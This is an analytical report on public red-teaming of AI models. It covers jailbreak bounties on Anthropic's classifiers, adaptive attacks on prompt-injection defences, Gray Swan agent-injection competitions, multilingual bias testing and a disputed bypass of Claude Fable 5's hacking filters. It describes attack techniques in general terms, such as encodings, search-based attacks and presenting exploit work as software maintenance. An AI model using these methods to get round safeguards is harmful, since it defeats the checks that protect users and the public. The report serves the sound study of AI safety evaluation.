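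The insiders had not found either problem before the event, but that doesn't mean they were unlikely to find them. The organisers had put the event together in three months, and the permissive setting was in the version they built for it. A careful check by an employee might have caught that setting. The crowd also put in a lot of work. Even at two hours each, the 495 participants would have spent about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one full-time employee.

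### How the rules changed what people reported

Participants submitted an average of 2.8 conversations each in 2023 and 0.4 reports each in 2024. The stricter rule probably explains much of the drop, though the events also had different models, prizes and software. The panel's changes to the bounties are clearer evidence, because the people and the model stayed the same. Participants submitted many single-prompt jailbreaks while these paid $50. After the panel closed that tier to jailbreaks, the security engineer moved on to systematic failures. But the small payments were probably useful for a while, because McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without them.

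The 2024 reports are also much easier to check. In 2023 a judge could accept a single bad reply, and neither the judge nor the participant would know that the model might give it only once in 50 attempts. In 2024 the software logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. The judges still caught several participants making claims that their own data didn't support.

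As far as outsiders can tell, developers got more use out of the 2024 event than the 2023 one. In 2024, the Allen Institute rewrote parts of the model card within two days and planned to use the jailbreak reports in the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard. The 2023 event produced a large dataset that developers could use for testing, and some general lessons.

The statistical rule works well for bias or invented facts, where the rate of failure is most of what matters. It works poorly for very dangerous information, because one correct answer about a weapon could matter a great deal even if the model refuses 99 times out of 100. The panel most often rejected reports for showing one example of a known kind of failure. A rule like that will sometimes exclude the first sign of a rare and serious flaw.

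Judging was a bottleneck too. McGregor and colleagues liken judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review. The panel had to decide what counted as harmful when that depended on the user's intentions, or when one country bans something that another celebrates. Participants had no tool for labelling outputs by hand, and the automatic scorers did more to confuse than to help. The panel thinks it coped partly because most participants were hackers trying to get past the filter. A more varied crowd would have reported more varied problems, and the panel would have needed more kinds of expert to judge them.

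Later competitions have been much larger than the DEF CON events. In one that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded. Participants were again given a fixed list, in this case of 44 harmful behaviours, so the larger scale allowed a more thorough search of harms that someone had already thought of.

### Testers who speak the language

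The English-only rule excluded the kind of attack that had earned the CSET winner a first bounty. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran an event focused on languages that the DEF CON judges couldn't handle. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama. They tested the models in English and in a language of their own country. IMDA told them to write like normal users and not to try to trick the models.

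Before the event, the experts listed the biases that worried them most. The Indian team put caste first. The South Koreans added physical appearance, and the Vietnamese pointed out that age bias in their country tends to favour the old. The standard bias benchmark that IMDA started from concerns the United States, though a developer might have thought of some of these biases anyway.

Local testers can catch errors that a company's employees might miss. In one of the Thai findings, the team told a model that a Thai idiom refers to stubborn old women, and the model repeated this false and insulting explanation. The idiom usually describes someone whom experience has made clever, which an employee might not have known.

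The experts flagged 2,209 responses, and human annotators accepted 1,335 as harmful, including 67.2% of those flagged in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA sees this as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, except in Mandarin and Hindi. The Mandarin exception would fit with Microsoft's test of Phi-3.5, in which refusals learned in English carried over well to Chinese and two European languages.

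But these percentages measure how often an annotator agreed with a red teamer. IMDA's staff and associates scored the English responses, while an annotator from each country scored the regional-language ones. This difference seems to have mattered for country-specific biases, which had the highest acceptance rate of any category in regional languages (77.3%) and the lowest in English (44.3%). The models may behave worse in regional languages, or annotators from Singapore may not recognise an insult that is obvious to someone from Hanoi. The samples are also small, with 79 such responses in English and 119 in the other languages.

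Some of the accepted findings may not be flaws. Testers sometimes forced a model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA's analysts suspect the model may just have picked whichever group came first. Swapping the order of the groups would have tested this. IMDA also reports that 86.1% of the successful attempts needed only one prompt, but it awarded three points for a success in one prompt and only one point for a success in three.

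After the main event, 308 members of the public tested online over 12 days. Annotators accepted 60.8% of the responses these testers flagged, almost the same as the experts' 60.4%. Each expert flagged about 41 responses in half a day, compared with about 10 for each online tester. The online testers could come and go as they pleased, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

IMDA's second event, in January 2026, avoided the problem of subjective judges. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract a hidden piece of text from seven simulated applications, first as an English challenge and also in a translated version. A tester either had the text or didn't. The results in IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) are more mixed than its warning about weak protection outside English suggests:

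| Kind of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploits differences between languages | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Exploits how the model splits up text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appeals to authority or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Disguises the request as another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The second row shows a large gap, but the third shows one in the opposite direction and the fourth is close to a tie. Each tester also attempted the same seven challenges twice, so practice probably helped in whichever language came second. In the most striking case, a tester needed 58 attempts in English and one in Khmer, using the same simple question. That could easily be luck, since IMDA also found that identical prompts leaked the text only some of the time.

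The Vietnamese team's experience is more informative about who should do the testing. The team solved its easy challenges within 30 minutes, then tried the same approach on applications in other languages, such as Malay, with less success. If weaknesses differ this much between languages, a developer can't cover Southeast Asia with one tester from the region. It could still hire a tester for each language, just as it could hire a chemist. Public events are a cheap way to reach many such people at once, if someone can judge their reports.

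### The same applications, tested three ways

IMDA's 2024 testers pretended to be ordinary users, but actual ordinary users might find different flaws from people who attack a system on purpose. NIST had both groups test the same applications in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

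Each application did one or more of three harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones: discussing a TV series without revealing spoilers (a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information), planning meals around someone's diet, or planning a trip without inventing facts. NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it used a short list of preset prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it to get something done.

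NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk:

| Application and task | Preset prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each method gave the highest risk score for one of the applications. A developer that relied only on red teaming would have rated application C about half as risky as the preset prompts indicated. This is some of the most direct evidence that different kinds of testing cover different things, but the scores combine several measurements, so the result needs a closer look.

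The scores for red teaming and ordinary use each average two numbers, one from NIST's annotators and one from the testers' own questionnaires. The preset prompts have only the annotators' number because no testers were involved. For application B, the annotators gave red teaming a slightly higher risk score than ordinary use, 3.75 against 3.58, but the questionnaires gave ordinary use the higher overall score. On the question of whether the application had revealed spoilers, ordinary users gave it a risk score of zero. They did find its answers only moderately helpful, complete and satisfying. Red teamers were not asked about these shortcomings in the same way, and the task was designed to test whether the application revealed spoilers.

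On the annotators' scores alone, red teaming and ordinary use are within half a point of each other for all three applications. The preset prompts scored much lower for A and B and much higher for C. Application C was tested on only eight preset prompts, which asked for a barbecue menu that was at various points vegetarian, cheap, nut-free, suitable for someone with coeliac disease, and as raw as possible. The application may have had trouble with a combination of demands that most people would never make in one conversation.

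NIST's annotators also had trouble deciding what counted as a violation, even though the exercise was about recipes and TV plots and NIST had written the rules itself. In their first, uncalibrated judgements, they recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, and could not decide the other 111 cases (15% of the total).

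## Public attacks on defences that had passed their developers' tests

Attacks on a defence should be easier to score than NIST's chats about recipes and TV plots, because the developer has said in advance what the defence will block. In three sets of tests, outsiders attacked filters built by Anthropic, twelve defences whose developers had mostly published excellent results, and AI agents running on models from most of the large developers. The outsiders nearly always got past them eventually. But they usually had a better method or many more hours than the developers' published tests, so it's unclear how much being outsiders helped.

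### Three tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the model's reply as it is generated and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the constitution.

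The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reason that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs detailed help with nearly all of them. Someone with a 60% chance of a good answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. (A patient attacker can try a step again, which this sum ignores.)

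Anthropic first ran a bug bounty for invited participants on a prototype of the classifiers. It then rebuilt the system, ran the automated test that it published, and opened a demonstration to the public.

Anthropic ran the bounty with HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Around 183 took an active part over two months. They had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the participant had got the model to answer.

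Participants filed 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Even these figures may overstate the attackers' success, because many of the best reports seem to have fooled the automatic grader, for instance with very long answers that gained points for their length.

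Simon Willison, a software developer and well-known blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a partial one would also expose worrying gaps. Anthropic paid for partial jailbreaks and published how far they got, so his criticism applies more to the headline result than to the bounty.

One report did at first appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to an error in its system setup that let participants receive up to 128 tokens (very roughly 100 words) after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifiers had worked. That is reasonable for a paper about classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. The error is probably the clearest case in the bounty of something that insiders had missed, since Anthropic is unlikely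 to have paid people to attack a filter that it knew was leaking. However, a fairly simple internal check might have caught it.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. The rebuilt classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. To test them, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, drawing on published attacks and ideas from its own red team. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and no single method of altering the prompts got answers to all ten questions in the test.

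The public demonstration ran for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's online post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, and it called another entrant's jailbreak borderline.

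| | Invited bounty | Automated test | Public demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | Prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Rebuilt classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chemical-weapons classifiers |
| Testers | 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Hours | About 4,720 | Not applicable | About 3,700 |
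| Money paid | $95,000 | None | $55,000 |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak of the classifiers | 4.4% of prompts succeeded | Four passed every question, one with a universal jailbreak |

The figure of 339 participants may be too low. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the figure probably leaves out anyone who tried that question and failed.

### Hours per jailbreak

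Entrants in the demonstration spent about 3,700 hours on attacks and found one universal jailbreak. That is about 925 hours for each entrant who passed all eight questions. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks in an estimated 4,720 hours. The prototype may well have been harder to break, since it blocked so much. But even at the demonstration's rate, there was a 28% chance of finding none in that time. Anthropic estimated the bounty hours from usage logs and a survey, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which puts that chance between 13% and 42%. If the deployment error counts as a success, the two rates are almost the same.

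The tasks differed too. Most bounty hunters could resubmit a report only once after learning which answers had passed. In the demonstration, an automatic grader showed people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and they could keep trying. A real attacker, without that grader, would have to test an answer by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it says it would normally update them in response to attacks.

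The bounty programme and the demonstration gave participants different incentives. Bounty hunters earned money for partial success and could stop once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The demonstration offered no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every question and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. All four successes came after that. The money may have attracted better attackers, or people may have needed a few days of practice.

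The demonstration is more usefully compared with Anthropic's automated test, because both concerned chemical weapons and, as far as one can tell, tested similar classifiers. Anthropic already knew that some individual jailbreaks worked, since 4.4% of the 10,000 prompts in the automated test, or 440, had succeeded. Its staff had probably not found the universal jailbreak, or they would have trained the classifiers to block it before inviting the public. But the approaches that worked in the demonstration included ciphers and other encodings, which the automated test also used, so the outsiders had found a better attack of a kind that insiders were already trying.

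The public also spent about two person-years on the demonstration, and Anthropic has not reported an internal effort of that size on the same questions.

Anthropic has since used more of a mix of internal and external testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of the classifiers, credits two of its own contributors with red teaming and HackerOne with supporting the human testers. The British and American government institutes and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, also attacked "various versions" of the system, so their findings may not be comparable. Attacks on the classifiers have continued, and a reported bypass of those on Claude Fable 5 led to a dispute over how much it mattered.

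### Twelve defences and a better attack

Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers before publishing, but makers of defences often test them only with a fixed list of old attacks or an automated attack that nobody has adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections.

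Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In their search attack, one language model proposes text, and the program tries it on the defended system. Another model scores the result, and the first model uses the scores to write better attacks. They also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for attacks that worked. They used an older method, based on the model's gradients, against only one defence.

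Most developers had reported attack success rates near zero for their defences. The search attack raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt.

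For the defences against prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues also ran a standard fixed attack on the same tasks. The table below shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The search attack had up to 800 tries at each task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
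| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Someone who tested a new defence on that model with that attack would measure an attack success rate of 0% even if the defence did nothing, and might conclude that the defence was excellent.

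When the better attack's search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took 13 to 46 tries, depending on the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, it typically took 38 to 110. Any of the defences' developers could have run that many queries, though building a good search program takes skill.

Some of the defences gave partial protection. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, cut the search attack's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and the model could still complete normal tasks. PIGuard, a separate filter, stopped attacks about as well, but the share of normal tasks that GPT-5 Mini completed fell from 72% to 54%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

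### Were the attackers really outsiders?

Most developers had not run adaptive attacks on their own defences, so the study cannot fully separate whether outsiders are better at finding weaknesses or whether anyone using an adaptive attack would have found them. It provides much more evidence for the second explanation.

Some of the attackers were not complete outsiders. Sander Schulhoff, one of the study's main authors, had written the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the study cites. Model Armor is a Google product, and the researcher who built the search attack works at Google DeepMind. The search did about as well against Prompt Sandwiching and Model Armor as against most of the other defences. This only weakly suggests that the method mattered more than the employer, because the researcher may not have known how Model Armor works.

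The attacks on MELON are a better test of whether inside knowledge helps. This defence runs the AI agent twice, once with the user's request replaced by a dummy one, and raises an alarm if the agent attempts the same actions both times. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues gave it full knowledge of the design. Employees who built a defence already have that knowledge, so on this evidence they should be better at breaking it than outsiders are.

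Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, since the person proposing a defence is often "in the best position to find its weaknesses." Developers whose defences were later broken may have lacked the motivation to do this. Someone who wants to publish a defence they built has little reason to keep attacking it after the first few attempts fail, whereas a researcher writing a paper about broken defences has a strong reason to continue. An employer could change that by paying some of its staff only to attack its defences.

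### Five hundred people against a search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people attacked AI agents through a website. The participants' results can be compared with those of the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both were used against.

At least one person succeeded on all 29 combinations, while the search program succeeded on 69% of them. This gap probably overstates the human attackers' advantage, because up to several hundred people tried each combination and the program had only one run at each. Its results varied a lot between runs, so several fresh starts would probably have helped it considerably.

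Individuals did less well. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People put more effort into some combinations than others, so the best person might have done better with a fixed number of attempts at each.

The competition also shows why a crowd's average success rate is a poor way to judge a defence. Participants attacked the same task with and without PromptGuard, not knowing whether a defence was present. On five of the six models, attacks succeeded more often with PromptGuard in place. For one version of Gemini, the success rate was 9.3% without it and 23.8% with it. This is probably because the people who tried the defended version were more skilled, or had practised on the undefended one, rather than because PromptGuard made the models more vulnerable.

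### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan ran two larger competitions on its website, both targeting agents built on the developers' own models, with no added defence from a third party. It ran the first with AISI in March and April 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, which dealt only with indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls something the agent reads.

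| | 2025 | 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Judged successful | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

The similar success rates are a coincidence. The later competition used newer models and a harder task, in which an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its final reply to the user.

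Judging was imperfect in both. In 2025, a program, a panel of three language models or both decided whether an attack had worked. Participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI, but they had no reason to appeal when the judges wrongly accepted an attack. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade. One participant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the judges counted this as a success. Zou and colleagues give several such examples, so the true number of successes is somewhat below 62,000.

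All 22 models in the 2025 competition failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested. The newer models varied more. About 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, in 13 of 37 scenarios, compared with 8.5% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in every scenario.

It's hard to know how much of this the developers had missed. The 2025 competition included several unreleased models. Anthropic proposed the later competition, and Meta and other companies helped design it, so insiders had some say in what participants would attack. None of the companies published its own results on the same scenarios. They almost certainly knew already that prompt injection works, though they may have learned about particular attacks.

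The participants also had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. They could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan asked companies to turn off the extra filters they normally run alongside the model, so some of the attacks might fail against the finished product. A later round may correct for this by testing agents in the software that customers use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, mentions this three-week Gray Swan bounty, which Reflection co-sponsors.

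### Attacks that work on other people's models

Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken a strong model usually worked on weaker ones. The sample included 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, and some of their attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

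Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that works on a strong model exploits something basic about how language models follow instructions. Participants may also simply have developed an attack on easier models and kept improving it until it broke Opus, by which point it would already have worked on several others. Either way, an attack that breaks a competitor's strong model is worth trying on one's own.

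Internal teams can have less information than government testers. After the later competition, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but gave the government testers at AISI and CAISI all the attacks. The government testers would therefore receive an attack that someone had used only on Claude, but Google would not automatically learn about it, even if it would also work on Gemini. They could then find a flaw in Gemini that Google's team had little chance of finding, even if they were no more skilled. Companies could remove most of this disadvantage by agreeing to share the attacks with each other.

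Many attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the model they had already broken. On the Claude and GPT models, the repeated attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time.

### What a crowd adds

A crowd might help because it makes a huge number of attempts, its members think of different things, or it includes a few very skilled people. The evidence is strongest for the last explanation.

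In Anthropic's demonstration, four of the 339 entrants passed every question. In the later Gray Swan competition, a few people made a disproportionate share of the contributions. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. In each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, one person had written all the attacks. The broadest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

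These four people's groups contained only 98 of the 2,679 successful attacks in the sample, less than 4%. But the sample included at most nine successes for each model and scenario, so it would undercount anyone who used the same template hundreds of times. Two models also began to fail much more often at about the time participants discovered attacks that worked widely. A developer would probably learn more from those four people than from the next hundred participants.

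Having many attackers also helped. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the best person to attempt all 29 combinations failed on about seven, and somebody else succeeded on each of those. Hiring only that person would have missed about a quarter of the weaknesses. The program's 69% success rate suggests that a company could get some of the same benefit by running automated attacks many times and having a few good human attackers work on whatever remains.

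There is less evidence that crowds come up with new kinds of attack. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts from the later competition into 27 strategies, and two of the three most successful were forms of social engineering that researchers had written about years earlier. Much of the variety the crowd produced came from new wordings and combinations of familiar ideas. These can still matter a great deal, since a filter may block one wording and miss another.

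Skilled attackers aren't always easy to identify beforehand. None of the bounty hunters Anthropic chose from 800 applicants found a universal jailbreak of the classifiers, while a two-person team found one in a demonstration open to anyone. The systems differed, however, so the selection may not explain the result. At least one of the other winners would have been easy to find. The first entrant to pass all eight questions was Valen Tagliabue, a name that also appears on a 2023 paper about a prompt-hacking competition.

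A developer can use a competition to find the best attackers and then hire them, but another competition may cost less. The $55,000 Anthropic paid comes to about $15 for each hour that people spent on the demonstration, and more than 330 participants were unpaid.

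## Claude Fable 5: a reported bypass and a dispute over its severity

Anthropic ran another bounty before it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, this time on filters it had built to stop hackers. Two days after the release, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had got past those filters. A day later Anthropic withdrew the model from all its customers. People still disagree about whether the researchers found anything dangerous.

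### What testers found before the launch

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to a few trusted partners because it is good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to write a working attack on part of the Firefox browser, starting from known crashes. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 adds a probe, which scans the model's internal activity for signs of hacking, and a classifier, which examines what the probe flags. When they block a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead.

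Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks for most of the testers, such as creating ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Its main worry was again a universal jailbreak, in this case one that would work for most or all hacking tasks. Many testers attacked a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

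| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
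| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | About five days on each of two methods | A Firefox attack and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Probably the stand-in | About 20 hours | None |
| ALICE | Stand-in | Not stated | No tasks, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | None |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total testing time at "thousands of hours" and includes the US government among the testers. The system card accounts for little more than 1,000 hours, nearly all from the public bounty. The rest may have come from the private bounty, Anthropic's own staff and the US government, but the card gives no hours for the private bounty or the staff and lists no US agency among those who attacked the safeguards.

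Anthropic roughly estimates that participants spent 1,000 hours on the public bounty, which averages 36 seconds per attempt. The task can take many steps, so many of the attempts were probably quick retries. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or, unlike Anthropic's automated attacker, rewind a conversation after the filters blocked it. The private bounty was so hard that Anthropic continued it as hourly paid work to keep people interested.

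AISI made the most progress for the time it spent. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. AISI cautioned that these results were interim, and it was still testing when the model came out. Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak depends partly on its definition, which requires the jailbreak to work on long tasks as well as single questions.

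The unnamed partner also asked single questions, and Fable 5 refused every harmful one. But the partner used jailbreaks that were already public, while AISI developed its own.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

The Amazon researchers got around a refusal by presenting the work as ordinary software maintenance. Fable 5 then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

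According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials about the reported bypass on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

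Early that evening the government imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the controls as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

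The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### How serious was the finding?

The government gave no specific technical reasons in its letter to Anthropic, and most of what is known about its thinking comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials thought foreign adversaries could break the safeguards if American researchers could. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

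A narrow bypass can lead to a broader one, which is a better argument than any the officials are reported to have made. AISI had just taken about two days to extend its own jailbreak from single questions to parts of longer attacks. On 12 June, nobody outside Amazon could have known much about how far its researchers' method could be extended. Anthropic also said the model behind the filters was better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These facts seem to make a reasonable case for a few days of caution, but a weaker one for keeping the model offline until July.

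Anthropic responded mainly by comparing Fable 5 with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work.

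This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report weren't dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because the vulnerabilities were easy to find. If every model can find a bug, finding it doesn't show whether Fable 5 was using abilities that the others lack. A better test would use the same bypass on code with vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test like this.

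Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, also thought the finding was minor. Anthropic had given her Amazon's report privately and asked for her opinion. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic isn't paying her. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

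Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that tested its repairs. (What Anthropic called a "demonstration of an exploit" may be one of these scripts, since one way to check a repair is to try to trigger the bug.) She argues that the model did what defenders need it to do, and that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making it worse at defence.

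Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same process, because a model has to find a vulnerability to repair it. Moussouris wouldn't deny that such a tool has some use to attackers. She mainly argues that defenders gain more from it. That is relevant to whether the government should have acted, but a jailbreak could help defenders on balance and still be severe.

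About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls. Their signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Moussouris, who also signed, writes that the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report. The signatories also claim that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own tests. On ExploitBench, which divides exploiting a vulnerability into 16 stages, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 without its safeguards, and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44. The signatories have better support for their claim that other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do.

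Nobody in the dispute was neutral. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low severity rating because it wanted to put its product back on sale, and it chose the only outside expert who assessed the report in public. Kahn cites an Axios report that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have made matters worse. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and declined to discuss what it had told officials.

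Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the closest thing to a neutral assessor in the dispute, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But their judgment covers the safeguards as a whole, not this bypass in particular, and only Anthropic has reported it. CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity of the vulnerability was still contested, and no neutral body appears to have published a rating since.

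### A scale for jailbreaks

After the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks that help hackers. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

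An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but can't lower it. Published accounts of Amazon's finding allow only rough ratings:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero or close to it, if Anthropic's comparison is a fair test |
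| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Low to middling: several vulnerabilities, but exploit code for only one |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work and skill with language models it takes to mount an attack | Middling: a simple request, followed by several manual steps |
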